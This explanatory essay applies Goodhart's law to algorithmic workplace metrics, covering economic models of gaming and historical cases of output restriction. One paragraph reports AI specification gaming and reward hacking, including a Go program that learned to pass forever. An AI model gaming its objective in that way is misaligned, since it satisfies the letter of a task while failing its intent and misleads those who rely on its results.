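# How workers game algorithmic metrics, and what it shows about Goodhart's law

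## Workplace metrics and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, police forces and machine learning. Paid work is a natural place to look for evidence on the law because many warehouses, delivery platforms, call centres and offices now use software to assign, track, score or discipline workers, a practice called algorithmic management. Workers usually know at least roughly what the software counts and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

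In an invented example, a picker in an online retailer's warehouse collects the items shown on her handheld scanner. Software divides her scans by her hours and shows her supervisor that she picks 92 items an hour, against a target of 100. This pick rate is a *metric*, a recorded number by which someone judges work. The retailer wants complete, undamaged orders to leave on time and at a tolerable cost. This is the *goal*, whether or not anybody measures it. Because the goal is harder to measure than scans are, the retailer uses the pick rate as a *proxy* for it. The picker gets a written warning after three weeks below 100 and can be fired after a fourth. A metric's *stakes* are the pay, discipline, access to work or standing that depend on it.

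The picker could reach 100 by learning the layout and walking less, which would give the retailer what it wanted. Or she could skip the heavy items on the top shelves, where the device lets her, and leave them to the next picker. Her rate would rise to 108, but the same orders would leave the building at the same time as before. This is *gaming*, which means raising or meeting a metric by means that do not serve the goal in proportion. "In proportion" covers mixed cases, such as a picker who hurries and gets 5% more orders out for a 15% higher score. Calling something gaming does not imply blame, since some targets may be impossible to reach any other way.

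### How the scores are computed

A pick rate is items scanned divided by hours logged to picking, so it depends on how hours are logged as well as on how many items are scanned. Suppose a picker scans 736 items in an eight-hour shift, a rate of 92 items an hour. If she spent half an hour of that shift fetching a replacement cart, and a supervisor logs it as other work, the divisor falls to 7.5 hours and her rate rises to about 98, even though she worked no faster. Low rates typically lead to coaching, then warnings, then dismissal, while high rates may earn a bonus.

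The software calculates time off task from the same scans. It measures the gap between one scan and the next, ignores gaps shorter than some allowance and adds up the rest. Nobody observes whether the worker is idle, so a trip to the toilet, a jammed conveyor and a chat with a friend are all recorded the same way unless someone enters a reason. Workers who accumulate enough time off task can be disciplined even on a day when their pick rate was fine.

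On delivery and ride-hailing platforms, the acceptance rate is the share of job offers that a worker accepts, usually over a rolling window. With a window of 100 offers, each refusal lowers the rate by one percentage point and counts until the worker has received 100 more offers. The platform wants to match jobs to workers quickly and reliably. A worker's rate may affect their priority for better-paid jobs, how early they can access shifts, or how much detail they see about a job before accepting it.

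Office monitoring programs calculate an activity score by dividing the day into short intervals and reporting the percentage with keyboard or mouse activity. For example, 42 active minutes in an hour give a score of 70%. The score need not depend on what the person typed. It may influence a manager's opinion of the worker or determine whether a freelancer gets paid for the hour.

A customer rating is the mean of recent scores, commonly from one to five stars. Where most customers give five by habit, workers' averages sit in a narrow band near the top, and a few unhappy customers can push a worker below it. For example, a driver with 90 fives and 10 ones averages 4.6. Workers who fall below a platform's cut-off can lose their accounts, and with them the work. Because the scores come from customers rather than a sensor, a worker who wants a higher rating has to influence the customer.

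### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984) examined the problems that followed. Officials had been relying on a stable relation between the stock of money, national income and interest rates, which Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate. For the broad measure of money, this relation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart later attributed much of the breakdown to the new rules, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. At times banks bid so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and redepositing it. The measured stock of money grew without matching growth in the economy. This experience led Goodhart to remark that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure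 is placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart meant his law as a joke, and in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018) he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to be seen to hit it, and may look away when they notice someone manipulating the figures. The same point applies easily to supervisors. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities rather than spurious correlations, but that these regularities depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

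The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his claim that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His police example shows both effects. Some American departments were under pressure over clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could make the rate misleading by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also distort the justice process by offering a captured burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more burglaries, including some he may never have committed. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell and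 Goodhart with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a commentary on the auditing of British universities, she restated an idea of Keith Hoskin's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example involves no trickery. The more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another. Customer ratings that cluster near five stars likewise do less to distinguish one worker from another.

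Strathern's version is the most quotable of the three and the least exact. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell an effect that grows with use, but in Strathern's version a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Read literally, that would make every pick-rate target worthless from its first day. Campbell's version suits the workplace best because it predicts more damage where more depends on the number, and because it distinguishes damage to the score from damage to the work.

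### Four ways for a proxy to fail

None of these statements explains how the failure happens, but Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who has a goal *G* but cannot observe it, and so acts on a proxy *M*, for instance by keeping only the cases in which *M* exceeds some threshold. An employer who dismisses workers who miss a cutoff on a metric is a regulator in this sense.

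Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, then selecting for high *M* selects for both high *G* and lucky errors. A warehouse that promotes its fastest picker of the week promotes, in part, whoever had the easiest routes. Suppose pickers' true rates are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and luck adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The best estimate of the true rate of a picker who scored 120 is then 110. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that shrinking each estimate towards the average corrects for this. The correction removes the expected overestimate, but it often doesn't identify a better picker because it adds no information.

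In extremal Goodhart, the regulator pushes *M* into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. This happens either because the employer fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases or because the underlying process changes past some point. Between 80 and 110 items an hour, a faster picker may well ship more orders, but at 160 the extra scans may come with wrong items and strained backs. Data from the ordinary range may not show that this will happen.

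Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by changing something that is only correlated with it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Similarly, a manager who notices that the best clerks type a great deal and orders everyone to type more will get more typing, but not necessarily better work. Manheim and Garrabrant have a subtler case, in which a teacher trains general test-taking skill in a class that sits two tests. The correlation between the two sets of scores is likely to fall, because a trait that used to drive both has changed. The pupils may be no worse off, but further effort to raise the scores may achieve less than the first effort did.

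Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The variant closest to paid work is the cobra effect, named after a story, perhaps untrue, about colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. The regulator's incentive gives the agent a reason to improve the metric, in addition to the goals it already had. The agent then finds and changes some cause of the metric that the regulator had not observed or had assumed was fixed. For example, an office worker whose activity score must stay above 70% buys a device that moves the mouse. Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate category, named after Campbell, for agents who exploit a metric they know about without being offered an incentive.

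Adversaries work through the other mechanisms. Pickers who rush to earn a bonus, without any trick, can push a warehouse into the extremal range by themselves. This overlap is one reason to doubt the scheme. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second complaint is persuasive here because a lucky picker's score overstates her ability even if no worker has changed anything in response to the metric. If she disappoints after being promoted, that is no evidence that workers adapted. The first complaint is less serious, as long as one also asks how the adversary changed the link between the metric and the goal.

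Demski and Garrabrant also propose that the mechanisms appear in a rough order as pressure rises: regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, an employer who tries out a metric for six months before disciplining workers over it will learn little about how they will treat it afterwards.

AI researchers use the related term *specification gaming* when an AI system satisfies the literal objective or test but fails the intended task. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes it as following the letter of the instructions but not the intent. When the objective is a training reward, the usual name is reward hacking. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention a Go program that learned to pass forever once passing was a legal move.

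### What would count as a Goodhart effect

A *Goodhart effect* is a weakening or reversal of the link between proxy and goal, caused by pressure on the proxy. A rising score does not prove that this has happened, because scores also rise when people get better at their jobs. Workers' use of a trick to raise their scores does not prove it either. For example, an office worker might spend her mornings reading contracts on paper, which the monitoring program records as idleness. If she uses a device that nudges her mouse, her activity score becomes more accurate. Similarly, if every picker in a building finds the same way to add ten items an hour, a score of 110 now means what 100 used to mean. A fixed target then loses some of its meaning, but the ranking of the pickers is exactly as informative as before.

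The test therefore requires a measure of the goal that is independent of the score, taken both with and without the pressure, and a reason to attribute any change to the pressure rather than to something else. For example, a warehouse might find that a 10% higher pick rate went with 8% more correct orders before a bonus was introduced but only 3% more afterwards, while the figure stayed at 8% in a similar warehouse without the bonus. That evidence would pass the test. Failures also differ in severity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that whether the law is weak or strong depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur.

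Goodhart's own evidence partly supports the idea that targeting a measure makes it less reliable. The early 1970s brought an oil shock, a property boom and bust and a jump in inflation, any of which could have upset a monetary relation. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets. In Britain, the relation for narrow money held up while the one for broad money failed. This suggests that targeting contributed to the breakdown. However, central banks tended to choose whichever aggregate had the steadiest record so far, so its record was likely to worsen afterwards through regression to the mean alone. Regression would not, though, make the chosen aggregate worse than the ones passed over.

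There is good evidence that some English hospitals gamed a waiting-time target in the 2000s, but it is harder to show that the target weakened the link between recorded and actual waits. Thomas and Uminsky report that 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours according to official figures, while only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. The survey is the kind of independent measure that the test requires, but it shows the gap at only one moment. Patients may have estimated their waits as longer than the hospitals did even before the target, so an earlier survey is needed to show whether the gap grew.

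Most evidence on workplace metrics is incomplete, and each kind has different gaps. Economists can derive from theory when pressure should weaken the link between a metric and its goal, but not whether it did so in a given warehouse. Observation and interviews can reveal what workers do and why, including things that no record holds, but they are poor evidence of how common a practice is or what it costs the employer. Performance data may show bunching, which is an excess of results at or just past a threshold that carries a reward or penalty. Bunching is good evidence that people respond to the threshold, but little evidence about the goal unless someone has measured that too. Injury and error records measure things that the score leaves out, but a workplace with many injuries may have been dangerous before the targets were introduced.

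Researchers can identify causes more easily when the stakes change for some workers but not others. An employer or government may make that change for its own reasons, creating a natural experiment, or a researcher may assign it at random in a controlled experiment, usually with small sums and for a short time. Official inquiries and audits can compel the disclosure of documents and uncover outright falsification, but most begin after something has gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often metrics remain reliable.

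## What economic theory predicts about gaming

For a long time, economists' standard model of pay did not allow for gaming. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) explains that in this model an employer pays a worker according to output, which is defined as everything the employer cares about apart from the wage bill. The worker cannot game this measure, because anything that raises output serves the employer's goal by definition. The employer still has a reason to keep bonuses modest, because luck affects output and most people dislike a wage that depends on luck.

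The management scholar Steven Kerr had described this problem in 1975. His updated version of the article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), begins by observing that people find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or "at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Kerr blamed managers' fascination with simple numerical standards and their excessive attention to the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons adds the case of Sears, an American retailer whose car-repair shops paid mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, Californian officials prepared to close the shops, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

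Pretending to do the rewarded thing and neglecting the unrewarded thing are different failures. Economists have since worked out the arithmetic of both.

### Paying for a metric that workers can fake

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk a bonus for each claim the clerk records as settled. The clerk can settle claims, which takes real effort *a*, or can game the measure, *g*, by closing difficult claims and reopening them under new numbers. Measured output is *a* + *g*, and the bonus is *b* times that. The insurer gains 1 from each unit of *a* and nothing from *g*.

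Both activities cost the clerk something, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Let the total cost be *a*²/2 + *kg*²/2, where *k* measures how hard the metric is to fake. It covers the time and skill that gaming takes, the risk of getting caught and any discomfort about doing it. One more unit of real work then costs *a*, and one more unit of gaming costs *kg*. The clerk does more of each until the next unit costs as much as the bonus pays, so *a* = *b* and *g* = *b*/*k*. Gaming therefore makes up 1/(1 + *k*) of measured output.

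The two parties can use the salary to divide the gains however they like, so the best bonus *b* is the one that makes the total gain largest. The total gain is the value of the real work minus the clerk's costs, or *b* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*k*), which peaks at *b* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

If the metric is hard to fake, with *k* = 4, the best bonus is 0.8. The clerk then does 0.8 units of real work and 0.2 of gaming, so gaming makes up 20% of the score. If the metric is easy to fake, with *k* = 0.25, the best bonus is 0.2. The clerk then does 0.2 units of real work and 0.8 of gaming, so gaming makes up 80% of the score. The score is 1.0 in both cases, so an insurer that sees only the score cannot tell them apart, even though the clerk does four times as much real work in the first case.

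Misjudging *k* is expensive. Suppose the insurer sets the bonus at 0.8 because it believes the metric is hard to fake, but *k* is actually 0.25. The clerk still does 0.8 units of real work but adds 3.2 units of gaming. The score is 4.0, and the insurer pays 3.2 in bonuses for work worth 0.8. The metric also misranks clerks if some find gaming easier than others. At this bonus, a clerk with *k* = 4 scores 1.0 and a clerk with *k* = 0.25 scores 4.0, though both do the same amount of real work.

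An employer might also keep bonuses low because the metric is noisy. In the standard model with the same cost of effort, the best bonus is 1/(1 + *r*σ²), where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. The clerk's best bonus can be written as 1/(1 + 1/*k*), so the ease of gaming, 1/*k*, takes the place of *r*σ². Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) note this equivalence in a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Weak incentives at a firm are therefore poor evidence of gaming, since noise in the metric would also justify them.

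George Baker's 1992 model leads to a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that the worker knows when effort is useful and the employer does not. A call-centre agent, for example, can tell within a minute which callers need a long conversation, but a bonus per call pays the same for all of them. The agent then hurries the callers who most need time, without faking anything. The remedy is again a weaker bonus than the standard model implies. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that acting differently in different situations is mathematically the same as dividing effort among several tasks, so their model can represent Baker's.

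Gibbons sets out a simple version with two activities. The employer's benefit is *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, the metric is *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂, and each activity costs the worker half its square. The best bonus is

(*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²).

Under the formula, the bonus should be large when the metric is aligned with value, meaning that the activities that move the metric are the ones that create value. For the clerk with *k* = 1, only the first activity has value but both raise the metric, and the formula gives one half, as before. Correlation between metric and value is a bad guide to alignment. A division's earnings and its parent company's share price may move together because the business cycle drives both, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings still has a reason to neglect the long term.

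### When speed and care draw on the same effort

Oddly, Gibbons's formula sets the best bonus at 1 both for a perfect metric and for one that misses half the job, where the benefit is *a*₁ + *a*₂ but the metric is *a*₁ alone. This is because the model assumes that working harder at one activity does not make the other more tiring. Gibbons acknowledges that this assumption rules out the potentially important case in which activities compete for attention.

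Holmstrom and Milgrom centre their model on that competition. They assume that a worker can divide effort among tasks and that the burden of working depends only on the total effort. Unlike most earlier theorists, they also assume that people do some work without any incentive. Up to a point, the worker enjoys being busy, or at least doesn't mind it, and will divide the effort however the employer asks.

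Suppose a packer will happily put in six hours of effort for a flat wage. The employer asks for three hours on speed and three on care, and the value of the work is the product of the two, or 9. The employer then adds a bonus for speed, which it can measure, but none for care, which it can't. Each hour moved from care to speed earns a bonus and leaves the packer no more tired, so all six hours go to speed, and the packer might add a seventh to earn more. With seven hours on speed and none on care, the work would be worth nothing, even though the measured part had more than doubled.

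Even a bonus of one cent per item is enough to make the packer favor speed, because the packer has no reason to prefer care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best pay scheme of the form "salary plus a fixed rate" has a rate of zero. A flat wage is then better than paying for speed, even if the employer measures speed perfectly and the worker doesn't mind risk. This is the *multitask problem*, in which rewarding the measured part of a job draws effort away from the unmeasured part.

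Few jobs fit the extreme case, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for milder ones. If the measure of speed has no noise, the best bonus is the value of one more unit of speed, minus the value of a unit of care times the amount of care that the extra speed displaces. If a unit of speed is worth 1, a unit of care is worth 2, and each unit of speed displaces 0.3 units of care, the best bonus is 0.4. If it displaces 0.5, the best bonus is zero, and if it displaces more, the employer would do better to reward slowness. When doing one task makes the other easier, the formula adds the second term instead of subtracting it. A mechanic who keeps tools in order may work both faster and more carefully, and then a bonus for speed also improves care.

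Employers can also inspect quality, restrict what else workers do on the job, or give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Another option is to have supervisors judge the work that isn't measured. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for its piece rates, pays about half of a worker's compensation as a bonus based on the supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In some jobs, a metric can cover nearly all of the work that matters. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windshields, where switching from salaries to piece rates raised output.

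Holmstrom and Milgrom support their model mainly with patterns in contracts. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive. In their model, a strong reward for sales does less harm with franchisees because a franchisee who lets the kitchen deteriorate loses the value of the business. Commercial building contracts often reward finishing on time, but home-renovation contracts seldom do. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to the difficulty of checking quality in a house, though they concede that homeowners' frequent changes of plan are another plausible explanation. These patterns concern employers' choices, so they fit the idea that employers fear neglect but do not establish that workers would neglect anything.

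### Thresholds and proportional pay

The clerk and the packer earn the same amount for every measured unit, but many workplace metrics attach a reward or penalty to a threshold, such as a bonus for 100 deliveries a week or a warning for fewer than 100 picks an hour. The bonus gives a courier on 99 deliveries a strong reason to make one more. It gives no reason to a courier on 60 with an hour left in the week, or to one who has already reached 100. Under proportional pay, all three would have the same reason to continue.

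Gibbons notes that, in theory, a well-placed threshold can motivate a worker very well while leaving their income almost certain, provided the worker chooses their effort once for the whole period. Problems arise when workers can see their running total, which apps and scanners often display, and can adjust their effort day by day.

Workers can also gamble. Suppose a courier expects to finish the week on 95 deliveries, five short of the bonus, and can take a batch that is equally likely to leave the total at 90 or at 100. The average is still 95, but the chance of a bonus rises from zero to one half. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies workers who can add this kind of risk at no cost. Such a worker gambles wherever the pay scheme rewards a lucky result more than it punishes an equally unlucky one, so the employer does best with a scheme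 that never does this. If the worker is indifferent to risk and the employer cannot set pay below some minimum, the best scheme raises pay by the same amount for each extra unit of output. Barron and colleagues show that choosing when to record output is mathematically the same problem, so a scheme that encourages gambling also encourages workers to pile sales into a short period.

Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) tested several of these ideas at a pharmaceutical company in an emerging economy, using about 14,000 monthly observations from 458 sales territories over three years. The company had paid a lump sum to salespeople whose territory reached a quarterly quota. The researchers persuaded it to switch to a commission on all sales above a lower quota. They set the new terms so that a team that just reached the old quota would earn the same as before. Sales productivity rose by about 24%,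 with the largest gains among the weakest performers. Under the lump sum, salespeople had pulled sales forward when they were near the quota and delayed them until the next quarter when they were unlikely to reach it. They did less of both under the commission.

But they also neglected more of the work that earned no commission. Visits to pharmacies led directly to orders, while visits to doctors built up demand that no one could credit to a particular salesperson. Under the old scheme, a team that had reached its quota gained little from further orders and could spend time on the rest of the job, whereas a commission rewards every additional order. The comparison is between before and after at one company in a fast-growing market, so some of the 24% could be growth that the analysis failed to remove. The trade-off between timing tricks and neglect is less open to that doubt, because sales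 growth alone would not obviously produce it. Straight-line pay removes the problems caused by a threshold but can make the multitask problem worse.

### When the highest scorers are the wrong people

Employers also use metrics to choose whom to promote, keep or give the best shifts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this kind of selection with the same equation as regressional Goodhart, *M* = *G* + ξ, where *M* is the metric, *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. In most of their results, ξ is independent of *G*. They ask whether a higher *M* still goes with a higher *G* among only the cases with the highest values of *M*.

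This depends on the discrepancy's tail, or how common very large errors are. If goal and discrepancy both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, large errors are so rare that the link between metric and goal weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter. With an overall correlation of 0.99, their rough formula puts the danger point at about the top one in 50 billion.

Large errors are far more common under a power law, because each doubling in the size of an error cuts its frequency by the same factor. Suppose that pickers' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 items an hour, that recording errors follow a power law, and that a manager looks only at people who scored above 400. A picker with a true rate of 0 needs an error of more than 400 to be included, while one with a true rate of 100 needs an error of more than 300. Under a power law, errors above a high threshold exceed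 it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. If that average is a third of the threshold, the selected pickers with a true rate of 0 score 533 on average and those with a true rate of 100 score 500, so a higher score within the selected group indicates a slower worker.

As the cut-off score rises, the average true rate of the selected group first climbs, then drops sharply to the average for everyone. Extreme selection therefore loses the benefit of moderate selection, but in this case it does no worse than choosing people at random. If true ability has a thicker tail than the errors do, as it might where a few people achieve vastly more than the rest, the metric remains excellent at the very top.

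El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn the thick-tailed case into a rule of thumb for how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal, it can be counterproductive to select anything narrower than the top 49%. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are easy to apply too broadly. In one example where both the goal and the errors follow power laws, the metric is nearly perfect by ordinary standards and the reversal still appears, but only at about the top one in four million. The rule of thumb would have set the limit at a much less selective point.

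Gaming is unlikely to be independent of the goal, since the workers most in danger of missing a target have the most reason to game the metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify outcomes by what happens to the goal as the cut-off on the metric rises. The effect is *benign* if the correlation among top scorers falls to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum. It is *weak* if the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if it falls to the minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" more loosely, requiring only a negative correlation among top scorers. The pickers above 400 are a strong case by the older definition but a weak one by the newer.

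The effect is benign when the goal and the discrepancy are normally distributed and the goal varies more, whether or not the two are related. Some dependence even helps. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4, the discrepancy has a variance of 1, and the two are independent, raising a high cut-off by one point raises the average goal among workers who pass by 0.8. If errors tend to favour weaker workers, with a covariance of −1, the average rises by one point, because a strong worker has to reach the cut-off without much help from error.

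In the strong case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, the errors also favour poor performers but have a thick tail. Nearly everyone above a very high cut-off is then a poor performer with an enormous error, and the average goal falls towards zero. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the tail is somewhat thinner. Doubling the cut-off divides the average goal by four in one version and by eight in another with a thinner tail. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing who benefits from a metric's errors as well as whether those errors have a thick tail.

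Majka and El-Mhamdi did not model deliberate manipulation of the metric, but the clerk's example suggests where a thick tail might come from. In that example, the discrepancy is the amount of gaming, *b*/*k*. If *k* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among clerks, then each doubling in the amount of gaming halves the number of clerks who do at least that much, which is a very thick power law. The clerks at the top are the few who have found a very easy way to fake claims. This can only happen with metrics that have no ceiling, such as counts of claims, messages or items. Acceptance rates cannot exceed 100% and customer ratings cannot exceed five stars, so gaming them should produce a cluster of workers near the maximum instead of a few extreme outliers.

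### Predictions, and the assumptions behind them

Researchers can test several of these predictions in real workplaces. Higher stakes should raise the score more than they advance the goal, and the gap should be widest where faking is easiest. If people do some honest work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, the gamed share of the score should also grow with the stakes. This fits Campbell's claim that heavier use of an indicator corrupts it more. Suppose a clerk with *k* = 0.25 would do one unit of real work for salary alone. Gaming makes up none of the clerk's score without a bonus, 40% at a bonus of 0.2 and 64% at 0.8.

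A crackdown on faking is a sharper test. In the clerk's example, real work depends only on the bonus, so a better audit should lower the score without changing real work. If gaming and honest work compete for the same hours, real work should instead rise as the score falls. A new reward for speed should reduce care where the two compete and improve it where they go together. Thresholds should produce bunching, less effort once workers pass the threshold, and shifts in timing, all of which should shrink when the employer moves to proportional pay.

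The models assume that employers are well informed. Gibbons's employer, for example, knows how easily workers can fake the metric and sets the bonus accordingly. If real employers knew this much, the worst metrics would carry the lowest stakes and serious gaming would be rare. But an employer that adopts a metric because the software already records it may not know *k*. *k* also changes as workers teach one another tricks and employers close loopholes. Apart from the bonus, the clerk's gaming burdens only the clerk, whereas a picker who leaves the heavy items behind shifts part of the burden to a colleague.

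Workers may also behave differently than the models assume. They may not know the formula behind their score, so they cannot aim at it precisely. They may hold back, even under proportional pay, for fear that a good week will bring a higher target (the ratchet effect). Many take pride in careful work, and a packer with even a mild preference for care would not abandon it for a cent per item. But paying for speed could weaken the packer's own wish to do the job well, which psychologists call crowding out, and incentives would then do more damage than the models predict.

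## Factories, offices and call centres before algorithms

Sociologists who watched piece-rate workers in the first half of the twentieth century often found them practising *output restriction*, deliberately producing less than they could even though each extra piece would have earned them money. These workers wanted a middling score, unlike the claims clerk in the economists' model, who wants as high a score as possible.

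### The bank wiring room

The most famous case comes from the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, where Western Electric employed about 29,000 people to make telephone equipment. *Is there a Hawthorne effect?* (Geoffroy, 2019) reviews six experiments at the plant between 1924 and 1933, most of them run by a Harvard team. In one that began in November 1931, the researchers moved fourteen men who wired, soldered and inspected banks of telephone switches into a separate room, where an observer sat with them for about six months. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson published the results in *Management and the Worker* (1939).

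The men worked under a group piece rate, so more connections meant more pay for everyone. But they agreed among themselves that 6,000 to 6,600 connections made a proper day's work. A man who made more risked being mocked, shunned or punched on the upper arm.

The workers also misreported their output and hours. On good days, some reported fewer connections than they had made and used the surplus to cover bad days. They claimed more time for stoppages than they had lost. The office divided output by the remaining hours, so these claims raised their recorded hourly output. The figures were a poor guide to ability. According to Roethlisberger and Dickson, the slowest wireman came first in the group on an intelligence test and third on a dexterity test.

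Indifference to money probably does not explain why the wiremen limited their output, judging by another experiment at the same plant. Five women who assembled relays had been paid according to their whole department's output. Geoffroy reports that production rose by 12.6% when the researchers based their pay on the output of the five alone, and fell by 16.4% when the old system returned. Five people over a few months are thin evidence, and the women may have slowed down at the end partly out of annoyance.

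### Two peaks in a machine shop

Donald Roy was a graduate student at the University of Chicago when he took a job operating a drill in a machine shop to pay for his studies. *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000), the French translation of his 1952 article *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*, describes his eleven months there in 1944 and 1945. He kept a diary for ten of those months, usually writing it from memory after his shift. He told neither the managers nor his workmates that he was studying them.

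The company set a price for each type of part but guaranteed operators like Roy 85 cents an hour however little they made. Roy recorded the value of the parts he turned in during 1,351 hours of piecework:

| Value of parts turned in per hour | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 cents | 103.8 | 7.7% |
| 35 to 54 cents | 294.6 | 21.8% |
| 55 to 84 cents | 179.2 | 13.3% |
| Below 85 cents, exact figure unknown | 103.9 | 7.7% |
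| 85 cents to $1.14 | 88.6 | 6.6% |
| $1.15 to $1.24 | 83.0 | 6.1% |
| $1.25 to $1.34 | 496.3 | 36.7% |
| Above $1.34 | 1.5 | 0.1% |

Roy's hourly earnings averaged near the guaranteed rate, but he seldom worked at close to that pace. He explains that operators sorted jobs into two kinds. On well-priced jobs, which they called "gravy", they worked up to about $1.25 an hour, a quota they had set themselves, and then stopped. Roy calls this quota restriction. On "stinkers", where $1.25 looked out of reach, they worked slowly and collected the guaranteed 85 cents. Roy calls this goldbricking, army slang for shirking.

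The guarantee explains why small differences between jobs had such large effects. An operator who saw that a job could bring in $1.00 an hour might work hard and reach $1.25. If the job looked like 95 cents, hard work would earn him only ten cents more than idling, so he might let his output drop to 50 cents' worth. Two jobs that seemed only five cents apart could therefore end up 75 cents apart in the record. Inexperience doesn't explain the pattern, because both peaks appeared in Roy's first four months and again in the last six.

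To find out how much he was holding back, Roy sometimes worked as fast as he could. On one bracket job he made $2.55 worth of parts in a test hour and averaged $2.04 over a full day. He identified 20 jobs on which he could have beaten the quota, and calculated that at his best tested pace he would have needed 36% less time for them, saving 2.9 hours in an eight-hour day. That figure assumes he could have kept up the pace of fairly short trials. His diary gives a more cautious figure of 1.4 idle hours a day on quota jobs, averaged from March to August, rising to about two hours by the end as his skill improved.

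Losses on the badly priced jobs are harder to estimate because nobody was trying to work fast on them. The best evidence comes from a dispute over hinge bases that lasted at least nine months. The operators on one machine held production to two or three an hour in protest at a price of 23 cents each, and the company eventually raised it to 31 cents. One of them, Al McCann, told Roy that the fastest possible pace was one every 16 minutes, or 3.75 an hour. A few weeks later he gave up hope of a further increase and sped up. He was soon finishing his day's work in six hours, which Roy puts at about 5.3 an hour. McCann had been confiding in a friend when he gave the lower figure, yet he had still underestimated his own capacity by a wide margin.

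### Why workers feared a good week

Roy's workmates said the cap protected them from price cuts. When he arrived, an experienced operator named Jack Starkey told him that if he turned in $1.50 an hour on a certain job, the company's Methods Department would be there the next day to cut the price. Starkey said that two men on the same machine had once competed until they reached $1.65, and the company had halved the price. Another veteran recalled a price falling from $35 to $19.50 per hundred parts. Such cuts are a form of the ratchet effect in which the company lowers the price for the same work instead of raising the target.

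Suppose a machinist is paid 10 cents a part and makes 12 an hour, earning $1.20. She could make 20, but each part beyond the twelfth adds strain that she values at 5 cents. If she speeds up, she earns 80 cents more an hour for 40 cents' worth of extra strain, which leaves her $16 better off over a 40-hour week. The employer then sees her figures and cuts the rate to 6 cents a part. She now has to make 20 an hour just to earn her old $1.20, and the extra strain leaves her $16 a week worse off than when she started. Going back to 12 an hour would be worse still, because she would earn only 72 cents an hour.

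The second week cancels the gain from the first, and every later week is a loss. If the job will last ten weeks and any cut would come after the first week, speeding up makes sense only if she thinks the chance of a cut is below about 56%.

A reliable promise to leave the price alone would help both sides. The machinist would gain $16 a week, and the employer would get two-thirds more parts from the same machine at the same price per part. But once she has shown that she can make 20 an hour, cutting the price saves the employer $32 a week. She can foresee this, so she has little reason to trust a promise that the employer can break without penalty.

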